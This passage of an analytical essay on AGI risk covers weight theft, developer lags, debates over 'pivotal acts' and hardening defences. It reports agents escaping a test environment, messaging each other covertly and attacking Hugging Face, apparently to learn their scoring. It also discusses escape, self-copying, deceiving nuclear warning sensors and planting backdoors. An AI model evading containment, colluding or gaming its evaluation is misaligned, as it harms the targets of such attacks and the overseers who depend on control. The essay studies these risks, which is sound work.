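Someone who steals a model's weights can acquire its capabilities without waiting for their price to fall. The weights are computer files, and those of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, which an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second can copy in about three and a half hours. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked online in March 2023, about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers.

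A stolen AGI would not necessarily be uncontrolled. If it was aligned when the thief took it, it might obey the thief or refuse to help. But AISI points out that people who have a model's weights can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. The thief could also retrain the system for other purposes, or use it to build a successor, and lose control of the result. The leader would then have delayed its own deployment to work on alignment without making the thief's version safe.

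The thief would still need enough chips to run the stolen model. Mozilla's set-up for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 specialised chips, so most people who download that model can't run it themselves. A government or a large criminal group could probably get that many, but might run only dozens of copies while the leader runs millions.

Thieves can also take methods instead of weights. A researcher who changes jobs may know the key idea behind a new system, and a short description of it could save a rival months of failed experiments. The rival would still have to train its own AGI, but the theft would be much harder to detect than the theft of weights.

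### When there is no interim period

The leader itself could be the first to lose control of an AGI. If the first AGI is misaligned and escapes, the interim period never begins, because nobody has deployed an aligned one before it. The leader is the first to meet problems that appear only in the most capable systems. If its nearest rival is two months behind, it has little time to look for them before losing its lead.

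An incident in July 2026 showed on a smaller scale how a leading developer can lose track of its own systems. During an OpenAI test of hacking skills, AI agents got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (OpenAI, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, 2026). In a separate investigation, METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them.

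These agents were not an uncontrolled AGI in the sense used here, because OpenAI could act against them once it knew what they were doing. But the attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI did not find that its agents were probably responsible until a week later, on 20 July. A more capable system might use such a week to copy itself elsewhere.

The incident also complicates the case against open models. Hugging Face tried to get help from closed models during the attack, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It then defended itself with an open-weight GLM model, according to @IT.

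### Why lags may change near AGI

Today's lags come from a market in which companies sell access to their best models soon after they finish them. A company with an AGI might prefer to keep it secret and use it for its own research. Rivals could not then train on its answers and might not know what they were trying to match, so the lead would probably grow. Secrecy would also make the interim period much less useful to everyone else, because hospitals, banks and software companies could not use the system to strengthen their defences and would not know how little time they had.

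Hardware could slow the spread too, if an AGI needs far more chips to train or run than today's models do. A treaty that limited access to chips might then lengthen the period considerably, if governments could enforce it. But the computation needed to reach a given capability would presumably keep falling, so a limit that prevented AGI one year might be too loose the next.

The greatest uncertainty is what happens when AI systems do most AI research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software, and the improved systems then do better research. If the loop is strong enough, progress could become extremely fast without new hardware.

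If this makes the leader's research ten times faster, the leader would make as much progress in four months as it previously would have in forty. If task length had been doubling every four months, it would now double ten times, and the leader's system could handle tasks about a thousand times as long as before. A follower four months behind would only just be starting the same process, so the gap in capability would be enormous even though the lag was still four months. An aligned AGI might be able to do far more in those four months than current trends suggest.

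The same speed makes the leader more likely to lose control. Forethought warns that dangerous capabilities could appear suddenly and that safeguards could soon become inadequate. The leader would have to check each new system in days or weeks, or slow down and let the follower catch up.

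## Pivotal acts and the case against attempting one

A developer with a lead of a few months has little time to prepare the world for other people's AGIs, so it might do better to stop them from being built. Shutting down every rival project is the best-known example of a pivotal act, though the term is broader.

### What counts as pivotal

Arbital defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Its negative counterpart is an existential catastrophe, such as a misaligned AI taking over the world. Researchers first used "pivotal" for both good and bad events, which left them without a clear word for the good ones. By late 2021 they were using it only for events that secure a good outcome for humanity or drastically raise the chance of one.

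Arbital calls the definition "guarded" because its writers expect people to stretch the term. In their example, a funder who fears that AI will wipe out humanity offers grants for "AI safety". A paper about lorry drivers losing their jobs is much easier to write than one on how to control something smarter than its makers, so an applicant may argue that unemployment slows the economy, which makes countries more hostile and an AI arms race harder to avoid. Each step could be true, but the paper would be only one of thousands of small influences on the outcome.

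The same test excludes some impressive machines. Arbital describes an AI confined so tightly that it can only show whether theorems its makers chose beforehand are provable. It might be safe, and mathematicians would value it, but nobody has thought of a way to save the world with it. Arbital's candidates for pivotal acts include making some people far more intelligent than anyone alive today, and using a limited AI to prevent every hostile superintelligence from arising, ideally only temporarily. A world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies is a borderline case.

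*"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* is a complaint that people stretch the term to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. One commenter replied that a delay can qualify if somebody has a second plan that uses it. If another project would make the world safe as long as humanity survives for six years after the first AGI, then six years is enough. Without such a project, the delay only postpones the danger, as it does under a constant hazard rate.

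### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

In Arbital's main example of a pivotal act, a developer has an AI that can build molecular-scale machinery but is not allowed to model human minds in any detail. The developer asks it for a device that scans human brains and runs them as fast, accurate simulations. The AI must design the device without simulating whole brains as test cases. The developer then uses the device to copy fifty researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed, which does not by itself settle the long-run outcome.

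At that speed, each researcher would have more than 3,000 years to work on alignment during a four-month lead. A developer could get the same amount of work from 500,000 people at normal speed, but they would have only four months to build on one another's results. Much research has to happen in sequence, so the fifty fast researchers could get further.

Arbital counts the copying as pivotal, even though the researchers might still fail, because it changes the best strategy. The researchers no longer have to hurry to beat everyone else, and they have almost unlimited time to check their work. Nobody else has a comparable advantage, and theirs is large enough to decide the outcome by itself, unlike the one in the lorry paper.

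But the example assumes that the copies would stay sane, and keep caring about the people outside, for thousands of years. They would also have to wait for anything that happens at normal speed. A one-day experiment on a large AI system would take 27 years for them, so they would gain most on problems they can solve by thought alone. And the AI that builds the device can already construct molecular machinery, which makes it dangerous if its makers got its aims wrong.

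### Yudkowsky's argument that no safe AI is strong enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thinks this last difficulty affects every pivotal act. His usual example is "burn all GPUs", often quoted as "melt all GPUs". GPUs are the chips developers use to train and run most AI systems. In *AGI Ruin* (2022) he says he does not advocate this. He uses it as a mild overestimate of how powerful an AI would have to be to stop everyone else. He also uses it to test proposed alignment methods, and considers a method inadequate if it could not align a system capable of shutting down all the world's GPUs. He chose an act he would never recommend partly because he expects people to find all the real candidates unacceptable too.

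His argument has four premises:

1. Soon after one group can build an AGI capable of destroying the world, several others will be able to do so.
2. Unless something stops them, one of them will build such an AGI without aligning it, and it will destroy the world.
3. People cannot stop them with the means they already have.
4. Any AI that could stop them would itself be able to kill everyone if it were misaligned.

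Yudkowsky concludes that there are no "pivotal weak acts", because an AI too weak to do serious harm is also too weak to prevent others from building a dangerous one. Somebody therefore has to align a very powerful system on the first attempt, since failure would leave nobody to try again. He would settle for an AGI that carries out the act with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

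The first premise looks sound. Yudkowsky guessed that five other groups would reach the dangerous level within two years of the leader, and today's lags behind the leader are mostly shorter. But he treats the dangerous level as fixed. If people strengthen their defences during those two years, an AGI that could have destroyed the world at the start of that period might not be able to by the end.

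The second premise combines several claims. With enough developers, one will plausibly be careless and lose control of its system. Whether anyone could stop the escaped system depends largely on how suddenly AI becomes superhuman. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* predicts that an AGI that can do science and engineering will vastly outperform people, either immediately or very soon afterwards. Progress so far has been more gradual. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company could still act against them once it knew what they were doing. That is weak evidence about AGI, especially if AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates.

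Even a very capable AI might have to wait before attacking. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans* argues that an AI that suddenly killed everyone in a society like today's would probably doom itself too. Presumably it would first need machines to replace the people who run power stations and make chips. Building those machines could take a long time, and somebody might notice.

Yudkowsky defends the third premise by arguing that either there is an easy way to stop all rivals, which people could use now without waiting for AI, or they need an AI that can do things they could not have worked out for themselves. But an AI could also change what people are willing to do. Governments can already close data centres, though most do not want to. A frightening but harmless demonstration might change their minds. Yudkowsky considers a similar idea, in which a language model improves public debate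 by posting well-argued comments, and expects that it would not stop even one determined company. He may be right, but this is a judgement about politics and has little to do with how powerful the AI is.

He gives several reasons for the fourth premise. Skills carry over from one task to another, so nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. An AI strong enough for a pivotal act must also do things that its makers could never let it practise. For example, it cannot try and fail a thousand times to disable the world's GPUs, because other people would notice. Its makers have to trust that its good behaviour in safe tests will continue in a situation unlike any of those tests. He compares such an AGI to the core of a nuclear reactor, which stays safe only while its design actively keeps it safe.

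This argument is most convincing if the act needs one brilliant system. A developer might instead use a huge number of copies of an AI no cleverer than a good engineer, give each a small task, and have other copies check the results. No single copy could do much damage, but many together might, as the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack showed. A developer with a six-month lead also may not have time to check so much work.

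### When the holders hesitate

Yudkowsky imagines an AGI with abilities far beyond any human's. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, the first AGIs are weaker and would have to sabotage rivals by ordinary hacking. Herd thinks a government would be more likely than a company to order this sabotage, and more likely to start a nuclear war by doing so.

If the owners of an AGI put off a pivotal act, more groups acquire one, some of them hide it, and stopping them takes more violence than it would have at the start. Herd therefore fears that decent owners will hesitate until a worse owner strikes first.

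The more reluctant the other owners are, the more likely the worst one is to act first. If nine decent owners each have a 1 per cent chance per year of attempting a pivotal act, and a tenth, vicious owner has a 20 per cent chance per year of attacking, the vicious owner acts first about 69 per cent of the time. If each decent owner's chance is 10 per cent instead, this falls to about 18 per cent.

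The comparison starts only when the vicious owner has an AGI. Until then, a decent leader can act without competition. But if the lead lasts three months and the leader has a 10 per cent chance per year of acting, the chance that it acts in that time is less than 3 per cent. A short lead therefore helps only a group that has decided in advance to act.

Herd hopes that the first owners will see this when they talk to a superhuman AGI about world politics. They would promise to share the benefits of their AGI to win other governments over to the moratorium he favours. Then they would work out how to build a superintelligence with good values of its own. If a few groups with similar aims had AGIs by then, they could do this together. Herd also considers having a loose coalition of AGIs and their owners monitor everyone. He dislikes the idea unless some form of encryption could protect people's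 privacy, and he doesn't know whether it could. Eli Tyre, whom he cites, also thinks a pre-emptive pivotal act may be necessary, depending on what kinds of attack AI makes possible.

### Critch's case against planning one

If only a group that has decided in advance can act in time, the effect of that decision on the group matters. The AI researcher Andrew Critch discusses this effect in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He had met at least a dozen people who believed that the first company with a safe AGI should shut down all the others by force. He agrees with them that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if other projects continue, one of them will probably produce an unsafe AGI, but he rejects the conclusion that the first company should attack the rest.

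Critch expects such a plan to do harm long before anyone carries it out. The company would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy. Other organisations would be reluctant to work with it. As it grew, its staff would know one another less well and start to suspect that some colleagues were not committed to the plan. Once they had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves or shut them down.

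Rivals would learn that the company was prepared to destroy their property, because employees change jobs and talk. They might fear for their own safety, hurry to build an AGI first and take more risks with it. In a second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch adds that the company's own managers should be nervous, because a developer willing to break into other companies for the greater good might also be willing to steal the AGI.

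These are predictions about how organisations behave, and Critch offers no case studies to support them. They are plausible, though, and the behaviour they describe would make the interim period more dangerous. If a rival responds to the plan by working faster, the leader has less time to make its system safe, so it is more likely to lose control of the AGI it meant to use to protect everyone.

One reader thought the company's intentions would hardly matter, because an aligned AGI would talk its owners into a pivotal act if that was best and out of it if not. But this would require the owners to ask for the AGI's opinion and accept the answer. By then, the company would also have spent years hiring and racing with a pivotal act in mind.

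Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable computer hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI escapes onto the internet, but he does not want AGI companies to be in charge of them. He also thinks the companies do not need to do everything themselves, because long before a company has an AGI, it will probably have AI with other surprising abilities. It can show these to influential outsiders who did not believe they were possible, and the outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

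Some readers replied that supporters of pivotal acts had not overlooked this but were much more pessimistic about persuading governments. One wrote that "humanity should do X" is not a plan if nobody knows how to make humanity do it. Another described a trade-off between technical and political ability. The extremes are a person who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement without any political support and a ruler of the world who would not need any technology. Any realistic plan requires some of both abilities, and more of one when the other is lacking. By this reasoning, a developer with a weak or unreliable AGI needs the most help from governments.

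Another reader doubted the part of the argument that Critch had accepted. The reader suggested that the leading project might keep people safe while other projects continued, by supplying vaccines, threatening to shut down any AI that attacked, and helping rivals reach compromises. The reader later admitted that this approach had a major limitation, because careful work takes time and less cautious projects might overtake the safe one.

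### A pivotal process, and who would run it

In his second essay, Critch still wants humanity to make a large change of direction, but through a pivotal process that involves many people and institutions. His example is an "AI immune system", in which every computer network becomes much more secure and devices around the world can disable equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one company imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it.

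Critch thinks a process is safer because it changes the world piece by piece, and easier because nobody feels threatened by a single group with a drastic secret plan. He does not predict that it will succeed, and he says his example needs many more details before it could protect anyone.

Yudkowsky asked who would operate the devices, how they would monitor every computer on Earth, and what they would do to countries that refused to take part. He suspected the answer was a world dictatorship. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such measures are, whereas a vague proposal can easily sound harmless.

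Many institutions can share the work of building such a system, but someone still has to use force against those who refuse. However, force that many governments have agreed to use under published rules is different from force that one company uses by surprise, even if the equipment is the same.

Other readers discussed whether the system could work at all. Detectors that react to every suspicion will shut down harmless computers, but if they wait until they are certain, a rogue AI may get past them. They also need updates to keep up with new kinds of AI, but if the updates are constant, a rogue AI can attack the people who write them. A single company that tried to police the world's computers after a pivotal act would have the same problems, unless its AGI was far better than anything it had to catch.

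Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to any stigma on pivotal acts. He argued that even somebody who sees only a 10 per cent chance that humanity needs a pivotal act should want people to discuss such acts openly and prepare well. He also distinguished between reducing the risk from a particular product or project and reducing the overall risk. When American regulators blocked new tests early in the COVID-19 pandemic, they made it less likely that a faulty test would hurt someone, but the shortage of tests did far more harm. Similarly, a rule that slows down a careful AGI project makes that project less dangerous but may let a careless one finish first. Bensinger worried that a process with many participants would accumulate such delays, and that its complexity would hide its flaws.

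This is a serious objection if the process begins only when the first AGI exists, because governments rarely agree on anything within a few months. A process that begins years earlier avoids this problem, but it has to persuade people before there is an AGI to show them.

### Kulveit's objection to the concept

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, would prefer people to stop using the term. In the discussion of *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, he called it a "wrong-way reduction", the writer David Chapman's phrase for replacing a messy problem with a tidy one that is harder. In this case, the messy problem of reducing the risk from AI is replaced with the tidy problem of finding one act that saves the world, which may be impossible.

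Kulveit compares AI safety to the safety of a nuclear power plant. Engineers usually make a plant safe by intervening at many points, adding several layers of protection, and stopping failures in one part from spreading to the next. A team of soldiers could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor properly, but engineers do not usually plan for such rescues. Kulveit expects most AI safety to come from work like theirs. He also thinks developers will increasingly want some kinds of alignment because aligned systems will perform better, though he does not claim that this will be enough.

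Some arithmetic supports him. If ten independent measures each reduce the hazard rate by a fifth, about 11 per cent of the original rate remains (0.8 to the power of 10). Someone looking only for pivotal acts would reject all ten measures, because none comes close to being pivotal by itself.

The measures have to be independent, though, and reach the people who cause most of the danger. A careless developer who ignores one safety standard may well ignore the other nine. Even if the measures cut the hazard from 5 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent and it stays there, humanity has about a 61 per cent chance of surviving a century, but no chance of surviving for ever.

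Bensinger replied that Kulveit's rule was too general. Even if most complex problems have gradual solutions, he argued, that is weak evidence about AGI, which is unlike anything before it. Someone who relied on the rule would get no warning if AGI were the exception. He could not see how the world would reach a good future smoothly without anyone ever taking a major deliberate step. Kulveit answered that he had never denied that heroic acts sometimes work. He added that the forces steering AI development could become strong enough without any event that looked important at the time.

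Kulveit and Bensinger each thought the other's approach unlikely to succeed. In the discussion of *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Kulveit gave about a 2 to 5 per cent chance that the solution will be an act somebody planned as pivotal. Bensinger gave the same range for the chance that a pivotal process will save the future, if anything does. Kulveit attributed the disagreement to different expectations about whether AI capabilities will rise steadily, which would leave time for many corrections, or jump, which might leave time for only one. Bensinger rejected this account of his reasoning but agreed that a sudden, dangerous jump in capability would require an equally quick response.

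### Time pressure inside the project

In *Shutting down all competing AI projects* (2024), Thomas Cederborg argues that a group could still face time pressure after a pivotal act has stopped every rival from building an AGI. This pressure would come from inside the project, from the people in charge and those they answer to. He assumes that people have made some humans smarter and then built a limited AI that removes all outside competition.

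Such pressure could come from several groups. Partners in the project may disagree about what to do next, and each may fear that another will seize control. Voters may lose patience. People who are old or ill may not want to wait decades for a superintelligence that could cure them.

Cederborg worries most about the choice of an alignment target, meaning the values or wishes that a superintelligence should serve. A group in a hurry could choose a bad target and then build a system that pursues it perfectly. In one of his illustrations, the UN Security Council authorises an AI that permanently stops all unauthorised projects and ensures that a superintelligence will pursue whatever target its designers choose. The designers have to choose quickly, and one of the candidates has a flaw that nobody has noticed. Under it, people would live happily but have ever fewer descendants, until humanity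 died out after a few dozen generations without anyone objecting. If that candidate wins the political argument, the pivotal act will only have delayed human extinction.

The act would still have been worthwhile in this example, because without it another AI would almost certainly have killed everyone. Cederborg concludes that people should start studying alignment targets now, since they cannot count on having time later. Arbital's fifty researchers would be in a better position than most, because they would have more than 800 years even if the people outside allowed them only a month.

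### Power after a successful act

A group that can prevent everyone else from building an AGI can probably prevent them from doing many other things. It would have to find hidden projects anywhere in the world and overcome any government that protected them. The same abilities would let it find and defeat its political opponents. It would also have removed the only rivals with comparable power.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that control of an aligned AGI would concentrate power to an unprecedented degree, and that plausibly no human could be trusted with it. An AGI that serves one group gives no weight to the wishes of anyone else. The group could take over secretly or manipulate people into accepting its rule. Its members might start with good intentions and change their minds, or a government might force them to hand over the system.

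In principle, the AGI could serve everybody instead of a small group. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that this would, in theory, remove the conflict between safety and misuse. In practice, the designers could retrain it with the same methods to give it other aims. AI safety researchers also want an AGI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct it or change its goals. Corrigibility helps keep the AGI under control, but it also lets whoever is in charge use it for any purpose. If the designers made the AGI refuse such changes, they could no longer repair it if they had made a mistake.

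An act intended to be pivotal could prevent uncontrolled AGI forever and still produce a terrible long-run outcome. Under Arbital's definition, it would not count as pivotal, because its effect would not be positive. The people who carry out such an act therefore cannot be sure it was pivotal until they or their successors have given up the power it brought them or used it well for a very long time.

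An act that confers less power would reduce this danger. The fifty fast researchers could not command anyone by themselves, but someone who controlled their computer or acted on their inventions might. A group could also arrange beforehand for outsiders to share control of its AGI, so that no faction could use it alone. But people who must all agree will act more slowly, and Herd already warns that the owners could hesitate too long.

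Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung put more hope in measures that reduce the danger from both misaligned systems and their owners, such as easing the race between developers and having independent experts assess each system before release. The AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, wants to go much further and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios, its plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more open about their work, and spread power over more companies and countries. The plan resembles Critch's process more than Yudkowsky's act, and it would leave no single group in charge. But spreading power would also increase the number of projects that could lose control of an AGI, so the plan makes the world safer only if the slowdown applies to all of them.

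## What aligned systems could fix before others arrive

A developer that cannot or will not stop every other AGI project can still use its lead for hardening, which means making computers, public health, weapons and institutions harder to attack before an uncontrolled AGI arrives. An aligned AGI could find weaknesses and design fixes far faster than people can, but people would still have to test, build and install most of the fixes.

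Suppose it takes six months to find a weakness, one month to design a fix and five months to install it everywhere. If AI makes the first two steps a hundred times faster, the whole job takes about five months instead of twelve. Even a much better AI would save almost no more time unless installation sped up too. Followers are now about four to eight months behind the leaders, so a job like this would use up most or all of the lead.

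The best evidence so far comes from software. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave selected defenders hacking tools that they kept from the general public.

### Early access for software defenders

On 7 April Anthropic began Project Glasswing, in which about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, used a model called Claude Mythos Preview to search their software for flaws. Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it knew of no safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. In June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, among them suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

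OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, is open to more people. Since August it has had two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the company's general models with fewer restrictions, and Daybreak Red gives them models that OpenAI trained specially for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test in which the security model complied with 95 per cent of requests for advanced hacking help, and the general model with only 2 per cent, even under Blue access. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion of subsidised access over six months. Water systems, electricity grids and others with little money for security have priority, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders*.

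OpenAI's checks on who its users are can be light. Fernholz's *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* describes how Max Justicz, a computer security hobbyist, joined Daybreak Blue by uploading a photo of his driving licence. He used a model to examine code he already knew, and two hours later he had found a severe flaw in Ubuntu, a widely used operating system. He reported the flaw, and the code's maintainers fixed it. A criminal with a convincing identity document might have got the same help.

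In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. Given how far open models lag in hacking, the first defenders had a head start of roughly six months over people who rely on downloaded models, and probably less over rival companies.

### Far more flaws than fixes

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners found more than 10,000 serious software flaws in little more than a month, and several said they were finding flaws over ten times faster than before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Companies that own their code can often fix it quickly too. Customers of a commercial Anthropic scanning product used a weaker model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

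Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned over a thousand such projects itself and paid outside security firms to check the model's findings. The May figures here come from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, and the November figures from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026).

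| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

By November maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Between the two dates they fixed about 23 a week, while about 149 new reports arrived each week. At that pace they would need nearly four years to clear the existing reports. That estimate probably overstates the problem, since many of the reports were recent, Anthropic may not notice every fix, and sensible maintainers repair the worst flaws first. Anthropic's figures from May show that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, so the long delays come mostly from reports waiting in the queue.

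VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. The company, which sells information about software flaws, found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, a third of the number on the dashboard. By its count, the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings between early September and early November but only 15 fixes. It also found that attackers had exploited just two of the 442 published flaws it could credit to Anthropic. Most of the flaws could have been of little use to attackers, or defenders could have reached them in time. The low exploitation count is weak evidence about what an AGI would do with the flaws, since a capable attacker can combine several minor ones into one serious attack.

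The reports vary in quality. Outside testers assessed 97 serious findings from an early version of Anthropic's newer scanner, which sends results straight to maintainers. They found that 85 were good enough to report, 11 repeated known problems and one was wrong, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). But the maintainers of curl, a tool for transferring data over networks, rejected 19 of the 34 reports that VulnCheck examined and had confirmed only six, all of low severity.

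Even accurate reports take time to read, and some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reporting. The team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now gets about 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Tom's Hardware's *Nearly half of critical open-source software relies on just one or two* describes a list of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers.

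### Letting AI write the repairs

An obvious answer is to send maintainers a patch with each report. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits do this in a project called Patch the Planet. Its dashboard, on Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*, lists 2,055 flaws, 679 finished patches and 472 patches that maintainers have accepted. The accepted patches cover 23 per cent of the flaws, nearly twice Anthropic's share, though the two projects chose different software and different flaws. Two-thirds of the flaws still have no finished patch.

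Patches can also break software. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) reports that Trail of Bits reviewed more than 130 changes that maintainers had accepted and found 21 new faults. Most stopped part of the software from working properly, and none removed a security protection. That fault rate might be tolerable in a photo editor, but a hospital or power company would want to test each change first.

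Newer models may help clear the backlog. In November OpenAI used its latest security model to look for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. It found 948 possible flaws and prepared patches for them. Fernholz says only that the patches were ready, but The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a report that the code's owners had already installed them. The search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per possible flaw. If maintainers did accept hundreds of AI-written patches so soon, the backlog could shrink much faster than Anthropic's figures imply.

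An aligned AGI could presumably go further and approve the repairs itself. At present, engineers review and test the patches that OpenAI's agents propose, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI's Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) describes. Skipping this review would save a great deal of time, but it would also let one system change software all over the world. In 2024 a contributor who had spent about two years winning the trust of an overworked maintainer hid a back door in xz, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. A misaligned AGI that people mistook for an aligned one could do the same in thousands of projects at once. So how quickly people can harden software depends partly on how confident they are that their own system is aligned.

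### From a patch to a safer computer

A patch protects only the computers that have it. In March 2017 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw in Windows. Two months later a malicious program called WannaCry used that flaw to infect hundreds of thousands of computers, including many in British hospitals. Publishing a patch also reveals where the flaw was, and AI makes it easier for attackers to work backwards from the repair to an attack.

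Software companies usually wait up to 90 days before they reveal a new flaw, or about 45 days after a patch becomes available, to give people time to update. A six-month lead is easily long enough for that. It is too short to clear a backlog of several years, or to patch factory machines that nobody can switch off until their annual maintenance. Phones and browsers that update themselves would therefore gain most from an aligned AGI's head start.

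The gain may also not last. Mozilla repaired the 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in Firefox, and about half a year later OpenAI's newer model found 81 more. Some of these may have come with new code, but a stronger model can also find flaws that a weaker one missed. If each generation finds another batch, defenders have to repeat the search every time AI improves and get the fixes installed before attackers catch up. That would lower the hazard for a while but wouldn't ensure that it keeps falling.

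More durable methods remove whole classes of flaws. Programmers can rewrite old software in languages that rule out the most common memory errors, tedious work that suits AI well. They can also prove mathematically that a program does what its specification says. Researchers did this in 2009 for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines, and the proof took around 20 person-years. The Linux kernel, by comparison, has tens of millions of lines. An AGI that was good at mathematics might make such proofs much less work, and a computer could check them, so people would not have to trust the AGI. But a proof covers only what is in its specification, so it would not stop a bribed employee, for example.

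### Biology

Biological defences take longer to build, and attackers may already have a considerable advantage. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. According to one openly speculative set of estimates from 2025, biology strongly favours attackers today, and advanced AI is likely to help them create new pathogens quickly.

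AI could speed up vaccine design, but testing and distribution took far longer than design in the last pandemic. Moderna settled on its COVID-19 vaccine design two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December, after large trials, and about half the world's people had received a dose of a COVID-19 vaccine by late 2021. Governments and vaccine developers have since set a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat.

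Even 100 days could be too long to wait for a vaccine. If infections double every three days and nothing slows them, 1,000 cases become a million in 30 days and a billion in 60. People would need other protection until the vaccine arrived.

Earlier detection helps a little. Laboratories can read all the genetic material in sewage, and an AI could search the results for sequences that look new or engineered. In the same example, detecting the disease when a tenth as many people have it gains about ten days. That is enough time to close airports or distribute stockpiled masks, but far too little to start manufacturing masks.

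Masks are probably the cheapest part of preparing for an outbreak. Reusable rubber respirators cost a few tens of dollars each and can be stored for years. At $30 apiece, a stockpile for 50 million essential workers would cost $1.5 billion. In 2020, hospitals ran short of disposable masks within weeks because they and their governments had not stored enough and factories could not expand quickly. A good stockpile would let essential workers keep the power and water running during an outbreak they could not yet treat.

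Cleaning the air in buildings could slow a disease before anybody knows it exists. Better ventilation and filters help, and some ultraviolet lamps kill airborne germs with light that barely penetrates human skin. In room-sized tests, these lamps have removed most airborne germs within minutes. If a lamp cost $500, putting one in each of 100 million rooms would cost $50 billion before installation. Factories make far fewer lamps than that today, so governments would need to order them years before an emergency to have them in time.

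Governments could start on all of these measures now, without an AGI. An aligned AGI might improve the lamps, plan the factories and run the search for new pathogens, but a four-month lead would be too short to refit the world's buildings. A country that did all of this would still be exposed to diseases that spread by other routes, to attacks on crops, and to an attacker that released several pathogens at once.

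### Nuclear command and physical infrastructure

An uncontrolled AGI might try to start a nuclear war, or threaten one to get its way. Breaking into a launch system would be difficult because parts of these systems are old and isolated. The United States used eight-inch floppy disks in part of its nuclear command network until 2019. Deceiving the people in charge may be easier. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If an AGI could feed false data to several sensors at once, an officer in his position would have much less reason to doubt the warning.

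An aligned AGI could look for flaws in nuclear warning systems and help officers compare independent sources of evidence. But each of the nine nuclear powers would have to give it access. China is unlikely to let an American company's AI inspect its command network, and the United States is just as unlikely to let a Chinese one inspect its own, so each state would need a system that it trusts. Replacing military equipment tends to take a decade or more, but governments can change procedures much faster. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Leaders could also give themselves more time to decide before they respond to a warning, which protects against false signs of an attack, whoever forged them.

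Some weaknesses in power and water systems can also be fixed quickly, but others take years. Operators can use AI to find flaws in their control software, and OpenAI is offering them some of its subsidised access for this. But many of the machines stay in service for decades, and some can no longer receive updates. If an attack destroys a large transformer, the replacement may take two to four years to arrive. An AGI can speed up the design, but workers still have to wind the copper and move several hundred tonnes of metal.

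The ability to work without computers may matter more than perfect software. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, workers drove to the substations and switched it back on by hand within hours. A utility can train its staff to do this in a few months. Manual operation won't save equipment that has been physically wrecked, and it works less well in modern grids where utilities have dismissed the people who knew how to do it.

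### Manipulation of people

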